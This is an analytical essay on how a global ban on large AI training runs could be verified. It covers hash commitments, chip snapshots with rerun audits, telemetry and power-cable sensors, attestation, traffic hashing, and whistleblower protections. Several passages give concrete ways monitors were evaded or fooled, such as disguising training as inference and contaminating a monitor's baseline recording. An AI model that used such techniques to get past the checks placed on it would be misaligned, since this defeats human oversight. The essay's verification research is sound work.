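Many of the methods start with a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. A company can give inspectors a hash of its training plan, which cryptographers call a commitment, and the inspectors cannot work out the plan from it. If the company later has to show the plan, the inspectors can hash it and check that the two hashes match.

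In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten used cryptographic commitments to design an escrow for nuclear declarations. A state commits to a complete list of its sites at the start but reveals the entries step by step as negotiations advance. They used North Korea as their example. Scher cites the design in his survey of ways to verify a research ban.

A government could hash each AI data center's address and chip count together with a long random number, which would prevent an inspector from identifying sites by hashing every likely address and looking for matches. The government would then combine the hashes in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and continue until one hash was left, which it would give to the inspector. If the list had 1,024 sites, the government could later reveal one of them and use ten more hashes to prove that it was on the original list, while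 keeping the other 1,023 secret.

The escrow proves that a government has not changed its list of sites, but not that the list was complete. If a satellite found a large data center, the government would have to reveal the matching entry or admit that there was none, because it could not secretly add the site afterwards. The cryptography is standard, so this is one of the few methods that governments could use almost immediately.

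### One training run from declaration to spot check

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined commitments with logs on the chips. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 500 H100s, which takes about twelve days. The MIRI draft allows training runs of this size with approval.

Before the run, the company hashes its code, settings and data, and gives the inspectors the hashes and the planned total FLOP. During the run, built-in software interrupts each chip at random, on average once every ten days. The software copies the part of the weights in the chip's memory to the company's own storage and logs a hash of the copy. Across the 500 chips, it would log nearly 600 hashes. Because the company cannot predict when a chip will be interrupted, it cannot swap in false weights just in time. The company also saves the whole model at regular intervals,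 as developers already do.

After the run, the inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the logged hashes. The company must supply a hashed record of the training that led to each hash. The inspectors then choose a few stretches of training to repeat on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The company loads the real files, and the cluster checks them against the hashes, repeats the chosen stretches and compares the results with the saved models. Slight random differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the rules must allow small discrepancies. Finally, the cluster runs the agreed tests and reports whether the company passed.

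If the record has 1,000 stretches, the company has falsified a tenth of them and the inspectors repeat 20, the chance that they pick at least one false stretch is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If the company has falsified only one stretch in a hundred, the chance of catching it by repeating 20 stretches falls to 18 percent, and the inspectors would have to repeat about 230 to reach 90 percent. Repeating 20 stretches takes 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s can do in about a week.

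The inspectors must also visit enough chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days needs about 390 H100s. If a company owns 100,000, and 95 percent of the chips in the run have logged a snapshot, then a randomly chosen chip has a probability *q* of about 0.37 percent of holding incriminating evidence. To find at least one with probability *p*, the inspectors need to check *n* chips:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

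For *p* = 90 percent, that is about 630 chips a month, or 7,600 a year. For a world stock of ten million such chips, it would be about 760,000 a year. Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take up to 760 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The formula includes only snapshots taken after the run has passed the limit, so it covers only runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors would have to check more chips to catch smaller violations.

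Shavit's scheme could reveal a run's total compute, the kind of data it used and how well the finished model does on agreed tests. But Shavit presents it as a high-level design with open problems. Nobody has shown that it would prevent a well-funded company from forging a convincing record. The software on the chip also cannot easily tell AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight other proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include this kind of audit, in which declared work is rerun.

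### Which data trained the model

Records would be harder to forge if inspectors could tell which data had gone into the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to test this. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. Each saved copy of the model should therefore show the strongest effect for the data that the company says it used just before saving it. If a company invents a saved copy, the pattern is missing.

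Choi and her co-authors also use a hash of the training data to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item changes both, which makes it very hard to fabricate an innocent-looking training record for a finished model.

The tests use only 1 percent of the data and add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training, plus the computation for any stretches that inspectors repeat. They exposed an attempt to join two training runs and hide the beginning of one. Repeating a suspicious stretch also revealed secret extra data, even when it made up only 5 percent of that stretch. But a company that added a modest amount of data in a few stretches would escape detection. The experiments used models with at most a billion weights, far smaller than today's leading ones. The checker also has to see the data and the weights, so Choi and colleagues rely on something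 like Shavit's trusted cluster to keep them confidential.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stronger check, showing that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares them with methods that need less computation, such as rerunning part of the training, but give only statistical guarantees. The proofs don't require trust in the hardware, but the amount of computation they need is still the main obstacle to using them.

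### Telling training from inference

A chip's physical behaviour can also show whether it is training a model. After a model produces an output in training, the chip has to calculate how to change the weights. This extra work takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output, and it uses energy.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether the readings that Nvidia chips already provide are enough to detect hidden training. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. None of these contains text, weights or training data. Using 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, they built a program that distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

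About 3 percent of the readings from other work triggered a false alarm. In a data center with 10,000 chips that only ran finished models, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms every half-minute, so inspectors would have to wait for repeated signals before acting.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to evade their own program and improving it. On average, it detected 95.2 percent of training hidden by disguises that were new to it. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader had studied the program's inner workings. The hardest case to detect mixed small weight changes into long periods of inference. The program caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training across several chips, which is encouraging because large runs need many chips.

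These results hold only if the readings are genuine, and an owner who controls the chip's software could fake them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a sensor around a chip's power cable. The inspector owns the sensor, which takes ten million readings a second. It identified the type of work with 97 percent accuracy on previously unseen models. The hardest disguise to detect was again a mixture of small changes and inference, which was caught 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. However, someone has to enter the building to fit the sensor and probably has to stay to guard it, so the company gives up some privacy on its premises in exchange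 for keeping its data private.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson recorded what declared work looked like and had a monitor raise an alarm at anything else, so inspectors would not have to anticipate every way of disguising training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among lawful inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate.

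The monitor's weak point is the recording of lawful work that sets its alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples in that recording, the monitor completely missed the best-hidden training, and nothing showed that it had stopped working. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be weather forecasting rather than training. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in a data center with thousands of chips and many kinds of customer.

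### Certificates from the chip

Inspectors would need fewer sensors if they could trust the chips' own reports. Nvidia's H100 already has a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The chip uses the key to sign a report on the software it has started, and an inspector in another country can check the signature. This process, called attestation, shows that a genuine chip started an agreed program, without revealing anything about the data the program handles.

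*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to a similar system for ordinary processors, explains that such a report describes only the initial state. If someone breaks into the program later, the earlier report won't show it. Anyone who extracted the secret key could also sign false reports. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to a chip can do this, which is why his inspectors look for physical damage.

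A chip can prove its rough location in a similar way. Several servers in known places each send it a message and time its signed reply. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from that server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without moving the signing key. Inspectors learn which country or region the chip is in without having to learn which building.

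In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that chip controls that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years. Almost three years later, some of the parts are on sale. Nvidia sells chips with attestation, and in December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data center operators track their chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates attestation of AI work as needing research before regulators could rely on it, so the shorter end of the estimate looks too optimistic.

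Another approach adds a separate processor to each AI chip and seals both in a tamper-resistant case. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a processor that would measure what the AI chip does and sign a certificate if the chip followed the rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari still called building suitable hardware an open problem. For chips already in use, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests researching special seals and cameras that would at least reveal tampering.

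### A review that returns only a verdict

Attestation could also make automated code review more private. The company does not want inspectors to see its code, and the inspectors may not want the company to see exactly what their program looks for. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) presents a prototype for parties that distrust each other. They first agree on and lock a list of the programs and data to use. Each party then uses attestation to confirm that genuine hardware is running the agreed setup before submitting its material to a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read.

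In a code review, the inspectors would supply the checking program, the company would supply its code, and the only output would be "pass" or "fail". The prototype was not built for this purpose and lacks some of the cryptographic checks a treaty would need. Both sides would also have to trust the AI system doing the checking, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

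Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. Twenty such answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so inspectors who could choose their questions freely could gradually learn a company's methods. The treaty would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

### Hashing the traffic

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes everything passing through these cables. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company must submit the matching data to a secure facility, where a computer checks that the data came from declared work.

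The company can watch the cable that carries the hashes and make sure nothing else leaks out. The device also changes features of each message, such as its exact timing, that a cheat could use to smuggle information.

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give the inspector a 96 percent chance of finding one. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data center, which is a great advantage of sampling. But sampling is a poor way to catch a single crucial message. If a billion records pass through in a month, 3,200 checks have about a one in 300,000 chance of including it.

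Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of forbidden training out of the building, as long as guards prevented anyone from leaving with a hard drive, but it would not stop the training itself.

### Nvidia's objection to shutdown features

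In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors. He wrote that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states will try to exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, which researchers found to have flaws. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject the idea, because Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in one of its chips.

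Supporters of chip-based verification can answer that checking a chip does not require a kill switch. The added processor described above could issue a certificate that the owner may show to an inspector. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification feature that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Shavit points out that Nvidia itself used built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. That makes it harder for Nvidia to object on principle, but miners found ways around the limit, which supports Reber's doubts about security.

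The reply works for certificates but not for the MIRI draft as a whole, which would permit remote shutdown. Certificates could also have much the same effect as a remote shutdown switch if the authorities ordered owners to turn off every uncertified chip. A fault in the system that issued the certificates could then stop a hospital's computers, just as a hacker could.

### More assurance, more exposed secrets

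In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, not seismologists' findings, about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The two countries did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, uses the case to warn against expecting technology to solve the same problem for AI.

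The article argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. Each additional measurement gives more assurance but may also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power or which sites do military work. Limiting what inspectors see leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more inspections. Better AI helps inspectors detect violations but also helps them draw conclusions from data that seemed harmless. A series of certificates might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine this with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. The rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with stronger systems.

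This trade-off is hard to escape. A laboratory could hide the timing of its experiments by sending all its certificates once a month. But a thousand H100s need only twelve days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a forbidden run could be over before the next batch was due. Weekly certificates would reveal such a run before it finished, but they would also reveal more about the laboratory's schedule.

The article proposes monitoring that separates the finding on compliance from all other information and lets the inspected country verify what the inspectors collected and kept. The hashing device and the sealed code review both aim at this. War on the Rocks calls it conjecture whether such a separation can work against a state, which seems fair given how small the experiments have been. The 1963 case also shows that governments can reach some agreements without agreeing on inspections, since the two governments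 still banned the tests they could monitor from a distance.

### Hidden sites

All these methods work only if inspectors know where the chips are. A hidden data center has no sensor on its power cables and no device on its network, and its chips send no certificates. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips from the scope of their design, so finding them still depends on intelligence services, whistleblowers and sales records.

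Privacy-preserving methods do little about the H100s that smugglers have already brought into China, a few hundred of which could complete a forbidden run in a month. Shavit concedes that, because of chips already sold, his scheme cannot reliably detect training runs below a certain size. He also excludes personal computers because he considers it unethical to police how individuals use them.

### What the methods can show about autonomy

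The methods are better suited to checking a compute cap than a ban on autonomy. The table compares what they could show about each at a declared site if the technical problems were solved.

| Method | Size of a training run | Whether an agent acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and repeated training | Yes | No |
| Power and other physical readings | Whether training takes place | No, since an agent and a chat model do the same kind of work |
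| Certificate from the chip | Yes, if the chip counts its operations | Whether the approved software started |
| Automated code review | What the code is set up to do | Whether the program includes an approval step |
| Hashed traffic | Indirectly | Sometimes, if the secure facility analyses the messages |

Certificates and code review come closest to checking autonomy. A regulator could approve a version of the purchasing agent that stops before each order and waits for a person to approve it. The firm's chip would then sign a report that this version was running, so the regulator would not need to see any orders. This would protect privacy better than reading the firm's logs. But like the logs, the report could not show whether it was a person who approved each order, and it would not cover older chips or a second program elsewhere that acted on the agent's output.

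Hosting companies could apply some checks to their own customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys controls on running models at Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its findings do not apply to people who run open-weight models themselves.

Regulators might instead look for training that makes models good at acting alone. Shavit's scheme could in principle show how much of a run consisted of reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models at long tasks. But the best protection against forged records, a method by Choi and colleagues, does not work for reinforcement learning, because it requires the company to commit to its data before training starts and the model produces much of that data during training.

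## Could insiders and citizens replace state surveillance?

Insiders and citizens could not replace state monitoring, but they could give inspectors leads that satellites and sales records miss. Good leads would give a government less reason to watch everyone who might be breaking the rules. Reports are most likely to come from large secret projects, where hundreds of people know about the work. They are much less likely to come from a project of ten people or a firm that runs a forbidden agent. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

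### A right and a duty to report

In 1946, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the American atomic bomb, suggested that citizens help monitor nuclear treaties, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. The idea faded during the Cold War, partly because American officials worried about spying. Joseph Rotblat, another physicist from the bomb project, revived it in the early 1990s and called it societal verification.

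Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993) argues that a treaty on ordinary weapons can generally rely on checks that are 90 to 95 percent effective, but a global ban on nuclear weapons cannot, because a state that hid even a few could blackmail the others. Supporters of an AI ban face the same problem. Rotblat doubted that technical checks would ever come close enough to perfect, so he wanted every citizen to have the right and the legal duty to report violations to an international authority. The treaty would require each country to write this into its own law, so that telling inspectors about a secret weapons program would no longer be treason.

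Earlier writers had proposed ways to get people to report violations. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a revised UN Charter that would reward informants, offer them and their families asylum, and forbid any nation to penalise them. In 1961 Szilard suggested a tax-free award of $1 million, roughly $11 million in today's money. The accused government would pay it and get it back if the information turned out to be false. Lewis Bohn wanted to make it a crime to keep a violation secret. Rotblat was wary of rewards because he thought that people should report out of moral conviction and that money might encourage false reports.

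No disarmament treaty has tested Rotblat's proposal. Supporters suggested a "Rotblat clause" during the talks on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

Rotblat's evidence that people would cooperate was a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. Most people in each country favoured a duty to report secret nuclear weapons work, and at least half said they would do so themselves. Scientists and engineers were more willing than others (84 percent versus 69 percent). But people risk nothing by saying this to a pollster, and several governments have kept weapons programs secret. That would hardly ever happen if ten insiders each really had an independent 50 percent chance of reporting, because the chance of at least one report would be 99.9 percent.

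### What the MIRI draft offers whistleblowers

Article X of the MIRI draft contains much of Rotblat's scheme, but gives people a right to report without a duty to do so. It protects anyone who in good faith gives the treaty's authorities or a member government credible information about a violation. Employees, suppliers and officials qualify, as do relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of the report. Member states must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and the cancellation of visas. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts are void if they would block a report. Whistleblowers could report anonymously through secure channels, and member states would offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

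Scher and colleagues included these protections partly because nuclear safeguards lack them. Nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects people from their own government if they tell inspectors about a secret site.

However, the draft has a serious flaw that could expose whistleblowers to the governments they report. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a hidden data center through the anonymous channel. The treaty's technical body must protect her identity, but it must also pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Even without her name, the Chinese security services would know whom to investigate if only ten people could have written the report. Mistreating her would violate the treaty, but China could probably veto a finding against itself. An American who reported a secret American project would face the same problem. The treaty would need a separate office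 for whistleblowers that could withhold their reports from the accused government.

A more basic limit of asylum is that it helps only people who can leave. A 1949 American law allows the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, so governments can run such a program. But a hostile government can stop an informant at the border or punish relatives who stay behind.

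The draft does not promise whistleblowers money. Scher and colleagues mention payments as an option, but note that these might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. In his later survey of ways to verify a research ban, Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects because of their information. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

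That record is good evidence that people will inform on powerful employers if they can stay anonymous and expect a large reward. It does not show how many would have reported without the money. The method also needs an offender who can be made to pay. A company that trained a forbidden model could be fined, but a government that hid its own project would be unlikely to fine itself, so the treaty would need a separate fund for rewards.

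### How likely is at least one report?

If each of *n* insiders has a probability *p* of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a project, the chance that someone reports it is 99.3 percent with 500 insiders but only 9.6 percent with ten.

The figure for 500 people is too optimistic because insiders do not decide independently whether to talk. A government would choose staff for their loyalty and reject those most likely to talk. Everyone would also face the same punishment, so a threat that silenced one person would probably silence the rest.

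Suppose that fear keeps everyone silent in half of all secret projects, while each insider in the other half has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average chance is still 1 percent. The last column of the table assumes that everyone stays silent in nine out of ten projects and that each insider in the rest has a 10 percent chance of reporting.

| Insiders | Independent decisions | Half of projects silent | Nine in ten projects silent |
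|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% |

A larger staff cannot raise the chance that an insider reports a project above the share of projects in which anyone is willing to talk. Protection and asylum could therefore matter more than the number of staff, if they make people in otherwise silent projects willing to report.

Dividing the work into compartments also reduces the number of people who understand it. If only 20 of the 500 know that the project is illegal, the chance of a report falls to 18 percent, even if those 20 decide independently. An electrician might see a thousand chips without knowing whether the owner had declared them. A confidential service that checked addresses against the treaty's register would let the electrician report the building without understanding what the chips were doing.

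Reports may also come too late. A thousand H100s need twelve days to reach the draft's training limit. If the 1 percent is each person's chance of reporting over a year, 500 insiders have only about a 15 percent chance of producing a report in that time. Gathering the chips and staff would take longer, which would give people more time to report, but a state could do much of that under cover of a lawful project.

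Automation makes insider reporting less reliable. If AI systems did most of the research, a project that now needs 500 people might need ten. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would fall from 99.3 to 9.6 percent. The remaining insiders would mostly be technicians, guards and suppliers, who might know where the chips were but not what they were for.

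### Secret programs that insiders did and did not expose

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while it was building a secret program to make them. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, but no senior scientist described it to the West in detail until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. If 30,000 people had each had an independent 1 percent chance of speaking out, the chance of nobody doing so would have been about one in 10¹³¹. The long delay is strong evidence against assuming that insiders decide independently whether to speak out, at least in a state with effective secret police.

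Democracies have kept large secrets too. The wartime atomic bomb project employed more than 100,000 Americans, most of whom did not know what they were making. A few scientists passed secrets to the Soviet Union, but none told the public. Rotblat himself left in 1944 for reasons of conscience but did not reveal the project's existence.

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona, gave photographs and a detailed account of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. His disclosure revealed a great deal about Israel's arsenal but did not end the program. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no right to visit the site and check his account.

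An insider achieved more in Iraq, where UN inspectors were already at work. Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in 1995. Iraq then gave the inspectors many documents and admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. Kamel returned home the next year after a promise of pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days. His case supports combining insiders with inspectors, but it also shows why few people in his position would want to defect.

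### Protection for AI staff in late 2026

Some AI company employees have already taken risks to speak publicly. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

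These people disclosed concerns about safety and the pressure on staff to keep quiet. They did not reveal a hidden data center or an illegal training run, and there may have been none to reveal. Kokotajlo's choice shows that some staff will risk a fortune to speak freely, but it is weak evidence of how many would risk prison to report a secret project.

American law gives such people limited protection. Private-sector workers are protected mostly when they report particular kinds of lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff are not illegal. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would also cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S.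 1792*.

The bill's main sponsor, Republican senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Grassley and a Democratic colleague had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. But the Senate had not begun debating its version of that bill (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before January, supporters will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

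An existing California law, SB 53, protects safety warnings only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed whom the law covers. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who merely noticed a hidden cluster might not qualify.

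The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act, but it does not prohibit superintelligence.

A ban would fix one of the main weaknesses in these laws, the requirement that an employee show the model was likely to cause a disaster. Once a training run is illegal, an employee who reports it is reporting a crime, and most US states already protect employees who do that.

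However, security rules may make it harder for insiders to report violations. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. Such controls are sensible because foreign spies want model weights, but software that detects a spy copying files would also detect an engineer collecting evidence of a crime.

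### What outsiders can see

Rotblat also wanted help from people outside a project. Researchers at universities and campaign groups now study commercial satellite images and public records for signs of secret nuclear work. Bansak (2012) describes an idea for using ordinary phones as earthquake detectors, so that whole populations could help detect nuclear tests.

Amateurs could look for large data centers by examining satellite images, planning applications and new power lines. They would be much less likely to find 100 chips in an office building, and no phone sensor can detect what those chips are computing.

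Outside analysts also watch some countries more closely than others. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* notes that most of them work in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries their governments already suspect. If the same happened under an AI treaty, China could reasonably complain that citizen monitoring was in effect American monitoring.

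### False reports, leaks and informers

An offer of asylum can attract liars as well as honest witnesses, and a false report can do great harm when a government wants to believe it. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his story in its case for the 2003 invasion, but nobody found the laboratories, and he later admitted that he had lied.

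Suppose the authorities under the MIRI draft receive 1,000 false reports about one country and three true ones. If they used the year's 20 challenge inspections on reports picked at random, they would have a 6 percent chance of inspecting at least one real violation. If screening removed all but 37 of the false reports and kept the true ones, the chance would rise to 88 percent.

Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports and punished deliberate lies. That would reduce hoaxes but also silence the people with the most to fear. The American securities regulator has a better compromise, which lets whistleblowers report anonymously through a lawyer but requires them to identify themselves before they receive any money. The AI treaty could treat an anonymous report as a reason to look at satellite images or chip sales, but require stronger evidence before inspectors enter a building.

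Whistleblowers could also spread the knowledge that a ban is meant to contain. An employee might hand over a forbidden training method to prove that a company had discovered it, and the technical body would then have to share the method with both superpowers. Reporting a hidden data center carries less of this risk, because an address and an approximate number of chips would usually be enough to start an investigation. The draft reduces the risk of public leaks by protecting reports to governments and the treaty's authorities, but not to newspapers. A person who trusts neither governments nor those authorities would have to stay silent or, like Vanunu, go to the press without protection.

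The most troubling objection is that a society of informers is itself under surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had roughly one unofficial informant for every 90 people. Rotblat knew that reporting carried the stigma of spying on colleagues, and hoped people would come to put loyalty to humanity above loyalty to their country. He also suggested that scientists keep a register of their colleagues and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. This would be much like the employment monitoring in the MIRI draft, except that private organisations would do it, perhaps without oversight by a court or legislature.

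Scher considers whistleblowing minimally invasive and hard to misuse. That is plausible if people have a right to report a few clearly defined crimes to an independent body, but much less plausible if they have a duty to report, especially in Bohn's version, where silence is a crime. People who feared prosecution would report colleagues on weak suspicions, and the authorities would acquire files on many innocent people. The MIRI draft is better than Rotblat's proposal on this point.

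### Leads for inspectors

Rotblat called citizens' reports a supplement to technical checks and never meant them to replace inspectors. Someone has to check whether a report is true, and a government accused of hiding a data center can deny it if nobody is allowed inside.

The two methods work well together because they fail for different reasons. If inspectors would find 30 percent of hidden data centers without help, and insiders would independently report half of them, the authorities would learn of 65 percent. Chip registers would also help the authorities judge reports, because a claim about a thousand hidden chips is more believable if a thousand chips are missing from the sales records.

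Good reporting channels could also spare many people from surveillance. The authorities could respond to a report about one laboratory by questioning its 40 staff, instead of interviewing all 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. They would still have to monitor large clusters, but would have a weaker case for routine interviews and for monitoring software on researchers' computers.

A ban on autonomous AI would gain much less from insiders. At the firm with the purchasing agent, perhaps three people know that nobody approves the orders. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 3 percent. For that to reach 50 percent, each person would need about a 21 percent chance of reporting. Few employees would risk reporting software that orders office supplies unless the state offered large rewards or punished silence. The state would have to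 do this in every workplace with a computer.

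## Would authoritarian states gain from a global ban?

Authoritarian states would probably gain something from a global ban, mainly because they could break it with less fear that an employee, a newspaper or a court would expose them. How much they gained would depend on how strong the inspections were. The Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons program under a treaty that had no inspectors. In the program's last years, it also destroyed missiles under a different treaty that had many inspectors. The MIRI draft provides for inspectors, but China and the United States could each block a surprise inspection on its own territory.

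The claim that a ban favours dictators can mean that they would enforce it at home more easily, that they would cheat at less risk, or that it would help them justify surveillance they already want. These claims need separate answers, because easier enforcement would help the ban succeed, while safer cheating could defeat it.

### Cheaper enforcement at home

A government that controls its courts can seize a laboratory's chips without paying for them, forbid a journal to publish a paper and search an office without a warrant. The American government would face lawsuits over each of these, and courts might let some companies keep working until the cases were decided.

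China's ban on bitcoin mining shows how fast an authoritarian government can act. Miners earn bitcoin by running large numbers of specialised chips day and night, so a mine resembles an AI data center in its hardware and electricity use. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from about 46 percent in April 2021 to zero in July, after the authorities cracked down.

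By September the estimate was back to about 22 percent. If that was right, Chinese miners were hiding machines that drew perhaps 2 to 3 gigawatts, as much power as 3 or 4 million H100s. The estimate relied on miners' internet addresses, which are easy to disguise, and some local officials may have known about the mines and ignored them. Still, the estimate suggests that even a powerful police force can miss a lot of hardware when people can make money from it.

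If China enforces the ban, being able to do so easily gives it no strategic advantage, because other countries get what they wanted from the treaty. The Chinese government would only avoid some of the expense and political trouble that elected governments would face.

### Cheating and the Soviet test

The claim that authoritarian states could cheat more easily is more serious. An American project that broke the treaty would have to stay hidden from congressional committees, reporters, lawyers and employees who could resign and talk. China could learn a good deal about American compliance from American news reports, but the United States could not monitor China the same way.

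A government could also gain a lot by cheating. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a gap this small, a government that secretly continued for a year while its rival obeyed the ban could take the lead. It would benefit only if it could control the AI it built, and Scher and colleagues doubt that it could.

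The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of three governments that kept its official copies. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories whose official purpose was making medicines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole weapons program employed 60,000 people at its peak. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. One factory in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of war.

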